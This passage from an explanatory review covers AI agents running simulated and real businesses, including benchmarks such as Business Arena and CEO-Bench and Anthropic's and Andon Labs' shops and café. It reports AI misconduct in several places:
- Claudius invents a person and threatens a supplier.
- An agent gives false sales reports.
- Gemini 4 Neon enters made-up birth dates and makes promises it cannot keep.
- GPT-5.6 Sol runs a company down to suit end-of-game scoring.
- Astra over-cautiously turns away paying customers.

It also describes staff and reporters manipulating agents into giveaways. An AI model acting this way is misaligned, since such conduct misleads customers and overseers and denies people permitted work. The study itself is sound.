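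The researchers then measured how much this knowledge was worth by running fixed strategies with no language model involved. One strategy chose products by weighing demand against the full cost of selling them, and bought more of whatever sold. It finished with $144,069 on average. A strategy of buying the cheapest products finished with $80,433, and one of buying in bulk without looking at demand finished with $65,816. The first strategy's lead of about $63,600 over the next best confirms that the simulated market rewards research, though not that any agent does the research well. Chasing rumours did less harm than ignoring events. A strategy that acted only on confirmed events finished $6,600 ahead of one that chased every rumour and almost $24,000 ahead of one that ignored events altogether.

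Pricing is difficult because the supplier's price is only part of what a sale costs:

**Landed cost = supplier price + freight + tariff + compliance costs + selling costs**

Suppose a lamp costs $10 from the supplier, and delivery and tariffs add $3 for buyers in one country and $9 for buyers in another. If the agent charges $17 in both, it makes $4 on each lamp in the first country and loses $2 in the second. Its sales figures could look healthy even though it lost money on every order from the second country.

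Pan and colleagues can trace each gain or loss to the action that caused it, which they could not do from the final balance alone. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose a supplier for a product labelled SH-04, worked out the cost of delivering it to Brazil, and set a price that left 31.5% of the revenue as margin. In the same run, it underestimated the delivery cost of another product, TB-03, and lost 37 cents on every dollar of an order.

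The researchers tested 15 models ten times each, and the table shows seven of those models. "Capital used" is the amount a model put into stock and pending sales as a share of its starting money. It can exceed 100% if the model reinvests its earnings. Margin is the share of revenue left after product, shipping, tariff and insurance costs.

| Model | Mean final worth | Runs that kept the $80,000 | Capital used | Stock sold | Margin | Mean fines |
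|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | 9 of 10 | 199% | 66% | 52% | $2,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | 10 of 10 | 167% | 94% | 39% | under $100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | 10 of 10 | 150% | 76% | 49% | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | 4 of 10 | 79% | 72% | 33% | $6,200 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $47,956 | 0 of 10 | 22% | 55% | 18% | $25,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | $43,064 | 1 of 10 | 61% | 30% | 24% | $23,000 |
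| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | 0 of 10 | 31% | 39% | 12% | $51,800 |

Across all 150 runs, 51% lost money. Six of the 15 models averaged less than the $74,000 they would have kept by doing nothing.

Missing permits caused much of the damage. An agent that sells without one pays at least $500 the first time, and the minimum rises to $2,500 by the fifth violation. DeepSeek V4 Pro's fines averaged $39,650, slightly more than its average loss. In one run it received an explicit warning and noted that it had to fix the missing certificate, but it never applied for one. It finished with 34 violations and $80,000 in fines, as much money as it had started with. A poor result on this test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is bad at judging markets.

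The order of the top three models is uncertain because their margins of error overlap. All the runs also took place in the same simulated market, and other models might do better in a different one. In *ERPBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that changing the competitors alone can change which model comes first. They gave six models 100 problems in running a manufacturing firm, first against scripted rivals and then against each other. The same model came first both times on only 21 of the problems.

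Pan and colleagues' best hand-designed strategy reached $436,195 in the same market, more than twice the best model's average. The program keeps an estimate of how profitable each product would be in each country. It first buys small amounts of many products, then moves money towards the ones that sell. It bought 52 different products, while the two leading models bought seven or eight. It kept a margin of 73% but sold only 61% of its stock, so selling all the stock is not always the most profitable approach.

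This comparison is a little unfair to the agents. The program uses only information that an agent could obtain, but its designers also built the market and presumably knew which evidence to trust. Of their five other strategies, one reached $260,000, but the other four finished between $127,000 and $170,000, below the best model's average.

### Simple rules as competitors

Comparing agents with a strategy of this kind is useful because a large profit may only mean that the simulation is easy. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models $1 million each and a fictional subscription-software company to run for 500 days. Each model sets prices, buys advertising, funds product development and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, but it can look for clues in a database of sales and cancellations and in simulated social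 media posts.

A fixed set of rules, with no language model, finished with $15.8 million. It kept prices constant, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted computing capacity to recent use. Claude Fable 5's best run reached $12.6 million, the highest of any model, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol's at $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8's at $2.4 million. No other model finished any run with more than the starting $1 million.

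Both figures in this comparison are best results, so they overstate typical performance. Each model had three attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million in one and went bankrupt in the other two. The $15.8 million comes from the most profitable of the many versions of the rules that the researchers tried in the simulation.

The scoring can also reward running a company down, because the simulation ends on day 500 and only cash counts. In GPT-5.6 Sol's best run, the company had no customers left by day 420, which would have left an owner who planned to continue without a business.

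*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer baseline and newer models. Its agent manages 20 vending machines in places such as factories, offices and housing estates for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It can choose among 1,372 products, which take about three days to reach a shared warehouse. Each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. The researchers estimated customer demand from the sales records of 99 real machines.

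The baseline program uses textbook formulas for managing stock. For each product, it compares the loss from a missed sale with the loss from an unsold unit. If a missed sale costs 2 yuan in lost profit and an unsold unit costs 0.50 yuan, the ideal stock meets demand with a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 0.50), or 80%. The program estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, restocks each week, and tests small price changes.

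This baseline program finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three of its runs, averaging 309,000 yuan. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 yuan, and none of their 12 runs beat the baseline. All 15 runs made a profit, so judged by profit alone, every model would have looked like a competent manager. GPT-6.1 Sol's result also suggests that the CEO-Bench result may not be a lasting limit, since CEO-Bench tested older models.

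### Bargaining and untrustworthy clients

In Vending-Bench, a language model writes the suppliers' emails. Chen and colleagues criticise this approach because the simulated suppliers may reward promises that no real business would believe. For example, an agent might win a discount by promising an enormous order next month. The same email might also get a different answer in another run.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by separating the supplier's decisions from its words. A rule-based program decides what price to ask, how much to concede and whether to accept an offer. A language model only puts the decision into a natural-sounding message. The agent starts with 100,000 yuan and runs up to four online shops for a year, with 6,886 products and 576 suppliers based on data from Taobao and Tmall, two large Chinese shopping sites. About a quarter of the suppliers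 are fraudulent.

Of 18 models, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, finishing with an average of 1.43 million yuan, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but ranked in the middle for profit. High sales seem to have made up for careless buying in this market.

Because the bargaining rules stay fixed, the researchers could also check whether agents improve with practice. They looked at 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. For 16 of the 18 models, they found no clear sign that the agent got lower prices as the year went on.

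*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests learning from experience more directly, by limiting what agents can remember. The agent runs a start-up with $200,000 and eight employees for a year, choosing contracts from a list. It can see only its last 20 turns and a notepad that it has to keep up to date itself. About a third of the clients are hostile. They offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. A missed deadline costs the company 35% of the advertised fee. These clients aren't labelled as hostile, so the agent has to notice a pattern of failures and write down the client's name before those failures drop out of the turns it can see.

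In two-thirds of the runs, the model never listed a client to avoid in its notepad. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 spotted the hostile clients, and each finished with more than $1 million on average. Seven of the 12 models finished with less than the $200,000 they started with. He and colleagues also let four models see more than the original 20 turns of their history. Three improved at 30 turns and then got worse with more, while the fourth did best with 20.

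### How agents lose money

Leaving money or goods idle is one of a few mistakes that recur in several of these simulations. In Business Arena, Qwen 3.7 Max used only 22% of its capital while its overheads continued. In AutoVend, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted less stock than any other model, but machines stood completely empty on 25% of the days it was responsible for them, often while it had suitable products in the warehouse.

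Other agents buy stock that doesn't sell. MiniMax M3 sold only 30% of its stock in Business Arena. A Kimi K3 agent in AutoVend ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, although some of them had stopped selling. It ordered another 80 units of one such product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. Unsold stock ties up money, takes up paid storage and eventually expires.

Many agents also fail to account for part of the cost of a sale. In one Business Arena run, MiniMax M2.5 gave each product a single price everywhere, even though it had information that delivery costs differed by country. As a result, 98 of its 142 orders brought in less than their landed cost. In AutoVend, a DeepSeek agent paid 35 yuan to visit a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day, and added four items to it.

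Finally, agents repeat mistakes that they have already identified. Some of this is forgetting, but often the agent still has the information and does not act on it. In YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a rule in its notepad to take one task at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in that test, once accepted a contract from a client it had blacklisted. In AutoVend, GLM-5.3-Flash asked to move more units than the warehouse held, corrected the order when the program rejected it, and made the same request five days later. Better notes would not have been enough in the first two cases, because the right rule was already written down.

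### What the best runs do differently

The most successful agents in Business Arena reinvested their income. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol spent more on stock over the 30 days than they had started with, which they could do only because earlier purchases had sold. They also turned their reasoning into programs. Gemini wrote one that calculated the landed cost for each country and undercut competitors only when at least a 15% margin remained. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote filters that rejected risky products before it spent anything. A program applies the same rule every day, which may counter an agent's tendency to ignore its own rules. It also repeats any error in the rule, as MiniMax M2.5's pricing program did.

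Good agents can also recover from serious mistakes. In one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash left on day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It stopped its buying program, sold off slow-selling products, paused advertising and passed some delivery costs on to buyers. GPT-5.5 kept at least its starting $80,000 in all ten runs, although four models earned more on average.

In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. Such improvements are harder for the simulated competitor to copy. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also predicted their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than the weak models. These comparisons can't show which habit causes success, because stronger models tend to do many things better.

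A low score can reflect a model's scaffold, the software it runs in, as much as the model itself. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse in CEO-Bench when they ran in their own companies' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, than in the researchers' simple scaffold. In those tools they took far fewer actions per simulated day, perhaps because the tools' instructions are written for software engineering.

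An experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests that it also helps to wait longer before judging a shop's progress. They saved the state of the shop at intervals, let Qwen 3.8 Max continue from each saved state several times, and kept the most promising versions. Choosing every five days led to a final worth of $108,878. Choosing every day led to only $93,111, about the same as the best of six separate runs. After one day, a shop that has just spent money on good stock can look worse than one that has sold everything.

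### How much agents can discover

Simulations leave some room for agents to discover opportunities that nobody pointed out. The instructions in Business Arena do not name the best product for Brazil, and no message in Vending-Bench 2 identifies the cheapest honest wholesaler. An agent that finds either has noticed a price gap of the kind Kirzner described. But the designers put the gap there, and they usually made sure that a careful agent could find it. Pan and colleagues even adjusted the Google Trends data to correlate with the hidden demand. In a real market, a seller may search for months when there is no opportunity to find.

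In CEO-Bench, some of the 26 customer groups are hidden at first, and the agent discovers them by paying for market research. With the same random seed, the research always reveals the same groups in the same order. The agent has to judge whether the information is worth its price, which is a real business skill, but it doesn't have to think of a customer nobody had considered.

AutoVend's product preferences are probably the closest to those of an ordinary market, because they come largely from what people bought from real machines, so its designers did not have to decide which snack should be popular in a factory. However, they chose how strongly customers react to prices and did not check those reactions against real sales.

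None of the simulations can properly reward what Schumpeter called a new combination. Vending-Bench is the most flexible, since its agent can look for almost any product that fits in the machine, but in the first version GPT-4o estimated how well that product would sell. The others offer fixed lists of products, contracts or customer groups. An AutoVend agent, for example, has no tool for renting out the sides of its 20 machines to advertisers.

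## Running a real shop

Real customers make requests nobody planned for, lie about who they are, or walk past without buying anything, while simulated ones can only do what their designers programmed. Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, have put agents in charge of office vending machines, a gift shop and a café. People decided to open these businesses, and the agents had to run them.

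### A month in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and message its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. It could also email wholesalers and pay for physical help by the hour. Staff at Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and also restocked the fridge.

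Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It was much worse at setting prices. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small block of very dense metal, others wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

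Customers also talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and some used them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away a few items, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since they made up about 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius ignored easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online in the United States. Claudius could have made up to $85 on the order, but only promised to keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free.

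On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Claudius then noticed that the date was April Fool's Day, used an invented meeting to explain everything as a joke, and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

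### What ended the losses

The shop did much better in its second phase, according to Anthropic's December report, *Project Vend* (2025). Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic does not say whether the profits account for inference costs or the time staff spent helping.

The company replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, though it trained neither newer model specifically to run a shop. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item. It also gained a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, reminders, and a way to collect payment before ordering.

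Anthropic considers requiring Claudius to follow procedures one of the most useful changes. In phase one, Claudius tended to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, its instructions required it to research both before replying, so customers paid more and waited longer, but the shop could keep its promises.

Dividing the work also seems to have helped. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom products such as T-shirts, hats and a popular branded stress ball, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Many of the custom products made a decent profit. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, and this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them in-house.

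The other new agent was a chief executive named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash denied more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, while a full refund costs $10, so replacing discounts with refunds can easily lose the shop more money.

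Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, had many of the same weaknesses. The two agents sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence". Cash's sales reports were also unreliable. One gave a revenue target of $15,000 and current revenue of $2,649.20, but understated the gap between them by about $64. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite having Cash as its chief executive.

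These judgements about what worked are plausible, but the project was not a controlled experiment. Anthropic kept changing the setup, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models and how much from the procedures. The employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits on its own.

### Customers who tested its limits

Some employees moved on to subtler tricks. One asked Claudius to agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. At a January price of $0.80, for example, the shop would have owed the employee $60. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

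When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An employee also persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in.

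Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both the phase one and phase two setups in their newsroom. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that they quickly manipulated the agent. They persuaded it to give away snacks and even a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco shop run by artificial intelligence*, and the machine went bankrupt.

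A newsroom full of people trying to break an agent is far more hostile than an ordinary group of customers. Still, just a few such customers could cost a real shop a lot of money, because anyone who found a trick that worked could share it. An ordinary vending machine doesn't have this problem, since nobody can argue with it about the price. Limiting what the agent may give away would protect its stock, but would also remove some of the freedom the experiment was meant to test.

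### A gift shop in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how the company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to open a store and make a profit. It designed the brand, chose the stock and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras.

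The store sells books, candles, prints, games and its own branded goods. Luna ordered too many candles, according to the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The trade group Shop! Association, summarising a visit by the *New York Times*, lists a mug for $28, a handful of pistachios for $14 and a bar of soap for $10. The founders left out price tags so that customers would have to pick up a telephone and ask Luna, so they are partly responsible for any sales lost as a result.

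Luna predicted that the store would turn a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who wrote that $60,000 of the $100,000 was left by September, about five months after the opening, and that revenue was far below inference costs. The reporter found the store empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. When the reporter tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the store did not sell lollipops.

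Some of the missing $40,000 presumably went to setting up the store. But Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reported earlier in the year, after the store had opened, that Luna had spent about $13,000. If the two figures measure the same thing, most of the loss came later, from running the store.

Luna managed people too leniently. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

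The store may exist to market Andon Labs. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no other clear reason for it. In September the company began offering the platform behind its shops to other businesses, so publicity from the store could bring in income that would not appear in Luna's accounts, even if the shop never makes a profit.

### A café in Stockholm

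Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge. Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini, arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Andon Labs hoped that high setup costs explained much of the spending.

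Mona's purchases also caused problems. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) gives Andon Labs' own account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff warned that they would probably explode. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. On some days there was too much bread, and on others Mona ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

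By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to compare the two, but the café still had similar problems. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a screen on the wall that showed 18,486 kronor left out of 300,000 (about $28,000). The starting figure is higher than the one reported in May, perhaps because the two cover different periods. The barista found the new model more attentive to detail, since it checked stock down to the box and asked whether anyone had tried to sell a table some cinnamon buns. But the café had no cinnamon buns on the day of the visit because Mona had not ordered any. It had also booked a 150-person event without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no way to get in.

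The café had lost another 715 kronor by lunchtime that day. Losing even that much each day would have used up its money in less than a month. It was still open in November, so either its results improved or Andon Labs added more money. Better results seem unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported on 12 November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days its inference costs equal or exceed its revenue. Ten sales of 80 kronor each would bring in 800 kronor, which would not pay a barista for a full day even if the café had no other costs.

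### What people still did

All four setups depended on people for more than lifting boxes.

| Business | Physical work | Money and legal matters | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, phase one | Andon Labs restocked the fridge | Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler | Staff corrected invented people and events |
| Office shop, phase two | Staff delivered goods and filled shelves; Andon Labs engraved cubes | A person checked each purchase | Staff stopped the onion contract and removed the false chief executive |
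| San Francisco store | Clerks restocked and served visitors | The founders signed the lease; Andon Labs employs the staff | Andon Labs reminded Luna of its policy and carried out the dismissal |
| Stockholm café | Baristas made and served everything | Andon Labs employs the staff; an employee who lives nearby helps with the till | Baristas caught unusable orders and worked around missing ones |

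Andon Labs legally employs the workers. Fortune (2026) reports that they have guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so an agent's mistake cannot cost them their wages. The arrangement also means the agent does not have to handle some of an employer's hardest duties.

Accounts differ on how much the agents decide for themselves. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. A clerk at the store told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept asking him to remove an electrical cover that it mistook for a loose coaster. Even so, he called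 it a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

### New lines of business

Custom merchandise is the most successful new line in any of these shops, but the agent did not discover it. Employees asked for branded goods, and Anthropic created Clothius to supply them. Tungsten cubes also began with a customer's joke, and an employee suggested the pre-order service that Claudius launched as "Custom Concierge". Claudius deserves some credit for acting on these suggestions, which many shopkeepers would have ignored, but it passed up the Irn-Bru offer.

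Luna had much more freedom. Andon Labs let it do "whatever it wanted" with the premises, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*, and it chose to open a gift shop with a fairly ordinary range. Luna says it has agreed to sell art on consignment, which usually means the shop pays the artist only after a sale. This is a sensible way to offer more products without buying stock, but many gift shops do it. Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* notes that the store also sells tungsten cubes.

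Mona's 150-person event is perhaps the most promising idea, because one such booking could bring in more customers than two weeks of normal trade. It is unclear whether Mona or the guests proposed it. The idea was worth little without staff who knew about it.

### Better tools or better judgement

Anthropic thinks many of Claudius's early mistakes came from poor tools and instructions. It also suspects that training models to be helpful leads them to run a business like a friend who wants to be nice. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs similarly attributes Mona's duplicate orders to old purchases dropping out of the text the model can read at once. If these explanations are right, better records and some training in business would solve most of the problems.

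Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) argues that AI can carry out retail tasks quickly but struggles with judgement and context. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reads Luna's handling of the late worker as a sign that agents have difficulty acting without a direct prompt.

Phase two supports Anthropic's explanation in cases where the agent lacked a fact. An agent that can see what it paid for a cube is less likely to sell it at a loss, and the losses largely stopped. But in other cases the agent had the information it needed or could get it. Claudius could have looked up the price of Irn-Bru. Luna had its attendance policy in memory and found it as soon as someone told it to look. Luna's lapse was probably not isolated, because the model behind it, Sonnet 4.6, also broke a rule in its own notes in the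 simulation YC-Bench.

A weekly reminder to review attendance would have solved Luna's problem. But almost any mistake can be blamed in hindsight on a missing tool or instruction, so this explanation is hard to refute. An agent's ability to cope with problems nobody prepared it for matters more. The onion contract, the false election and the 5 a.m. delivery were all such problems, and the agents handled them badly. Anthropic still sees a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one.

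Neither explanation fully accounts for the losses in San Francisco and Stockholm, because a shop with few customers can fail under any manager. People chose the street in San Francisco, decided to open a café in Stockholm, and replaced the price tags with a telephone. Many new shops and cafés run by people also lose money in their first year. Neither company has published a comparison with a human manager who had the same premises and budget, so it is impossible to tell how much of the $40,000 a competent shopkeeper would have saved.

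## Starting a business with real money

In 2026, Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs tested something closer to entrepreneurship than running a shop or café. They gave agents real money and told them to earn more, and in two of their three tests the agents also had to think of something to sell. No agent made a profit, though some came much closer than others.

### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, models come up with their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit from real customers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies. Each company had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser, an email address and a way to take payments through Stripe. The agent could also create other agents to work under it. The companies launched on 30 November 2026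 and ran for 77 hours. A model's score was its average profit per company. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up in more detail.

The companies had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy, and offer something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. They were also not allowed to contact people who had not asked to hear from them. This last rule probably shaped the results most. A new website rarely ranks well in search results within three days, so an agent that can't write to strangers has to pay for ads. All 12 sales in the test came through Google Ads.

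The rules also excluded human help, but Astra filed 21 requests for it. Faisal mentions tasks that Astra and Fable passed to a person, so people may have done a little of the work.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss | Exhibit Volume, $18 | Tacky & Bright, $95 | Pine & Crew, $130 |
| | Shack Atlas, $30 | Translated by Tomorrow, $104 (1 sale) | ClearLoad, $265 (1 sale) |
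| | Nolan Drawing Office, $64 | Rescheck Desk, $134 (4 sales) | Hearthwish, $273 |
| | Jolly Take, $81 | Santa Picked Up, $177 (4 sales) | Giltpost, $303 |
| Largest loss | Gathered Portrait, $254 | Same Day Funeral Programs, $503 (2 sales) | DayRun Print, $311 |
| Average loss | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Total revenue | $0 | $697.91 | $128 |
| Total spending | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |

The spending figures are each model's revenue plus its losses, and they exclude the cost of running the models. Together, the 15 companies took in $825.91 in revenue and lost $2,742. They spent about $3,570 of their $15,000, so a lack of capital did not hold them back.

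Most of the ideas were familiar services with a short deadline. Fable sold energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, and funeral programmes at a day's notice. The names of its translation business and Neon's printing business also promised speed, an obvious selling point under the 24-hour rule. Santa Picked Up and Jolly Take seem to have been aimed at Christmas shoppers. None of these ideas looks like what Schumpeter called a new combination, but Fable did discover a need in the looser sense, because nobody told it that builders would pay for permit reports.

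Two of Fable's ideas brought in nearly all of its revenue. Rescheck Desk sold four permit reports for $316, an average of $79 each, and Same Day Funeral Programs filled two orders for $338, an average of $169 each. The other five sales brought in about $44. Rescheck Desk spent about $450, so two more sales at its average price would have covered its costs. Same Day Funeral Programs spent about $841 and needed three more. With so few orders, luck alone could have led to two or three more sales, or two or three fewer.

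### What a click was worth

Fable's 11 sales brought in about $63 each, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something. The income an agent can expect from each click is

**Value of a click = conversion rate × revenue per sale**

which for Fable was 0.017 × $63.45, or about $1.08. Eleven sales at that rate imply about 647 clicks. Fable's companies spent $1,711, which is $2.64 per click if everything they bought counts as part of the cost of getting a visitor. They therefore lost about $1.57 each time someone clicked.

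Faisal gives about 4% as the typical conversion rate for sites run by people. At that rate, each click would have been worth $2.54, and the 647 clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,642. Fable's five companies would have lost a total of $69, or about $14 each. They would have broken even at a conversion rate of about 4.2%, before the cost of inference.

This calculation assumes that the extra customers would have spent as much as the existing ones and that serving them would have cost nothing extra. If each of the 15 additional orders had cost $10 to fulfil, the total loss would have been about $218, still far below the actual $1,013. The 4% conversion rate is also a demanding comparison, because an established site has reviews and returning customers. A site that a person put up on Monday might not reach that rate by Thursday either. The launch was on Cyber Monday, one of the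 busiest days of the year for online shopping, so advertising may have cost more than usual.

The value of a click also varied widely between products. At a conversion rate of 1.7%, a click was worth about $2.87 to the funeral business and $1.34 to the permit business, but only 15 cents to a company selling something for $9. Even at 4%, a $9 product earns 36 cents per click. No improvement to the website would have made such a product profitable if clicks cost anything like $2.64. Fable could have worked this out before launching from the price, a guess at the conversion rate and a quote for advertising. The choice of product therefore contributed to the loss, along with weak selling.

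### Why the most cautious model won

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent an average of $65 per company on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf. Faisal reports that it interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. It also turned away a Santa actor who was available in time. Faisal counts the actor among the customers, though the actor was probably offering to work for the company.

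Andon Labs said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." This was correct for the ranking, since a company that spent nothing would have made zero profit and beaten all fifteen. Doing nothing would also have beaten several models in Business Arena, a simulation.

But Astra did not have much evidence for its view. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese summary of the test, Andon Labs thinks the conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. The numbers support this for any single company. At Fable's cost of $2.64 per click, $65 buys about 25 clicks, and a site that converts 4% of its visitors has a 36% chance of making no sales from them. Astra's five companies together would have had more than 120 clicks without a sale. That is better evidence that its sites were unconvincing, but little evidence of which ideas were bad.

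Neon was the most independent of the three and completed tasks that the others passed to a person, but it sometimes went too far. It entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms twice, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date because it would be "a false statement about identity". Neon spent $1,410 and made only one sale, for $128.

Fable's second-place result is more informative than Astra's first-place result about whether agents can start companies. Fable's owner would have learned that builders buy permit reports at about $79 and that the site or the advertisements need work. Astra's owner would have learned very little, but would have saved $114 per company.

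### One day to grow an app

Bottleneck Labs, which runs experiments on autonomous businesses, started with an easier task. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent called Saul took over an existing product, GutCheck, a simple iPhone app in which people with irritable bowel syndrome keep a diary of their symptoms. The app had 61 users. Saul ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had 24 hours, unlimited use of the model, a Mac with full administrator rights, an email account, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. It could also change the app's code. The scaffold regularly sent it a message to continue so that it would not stop early.

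The short form of the instruction was "Grow this business as much as possible, now." *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) reports that the full version was much harsher, telling Saul that this was the company's final review and that the company would close for good unless revenue and users grew significantly. Money left in the bank at the end would not count, nor would any result after the deadline.

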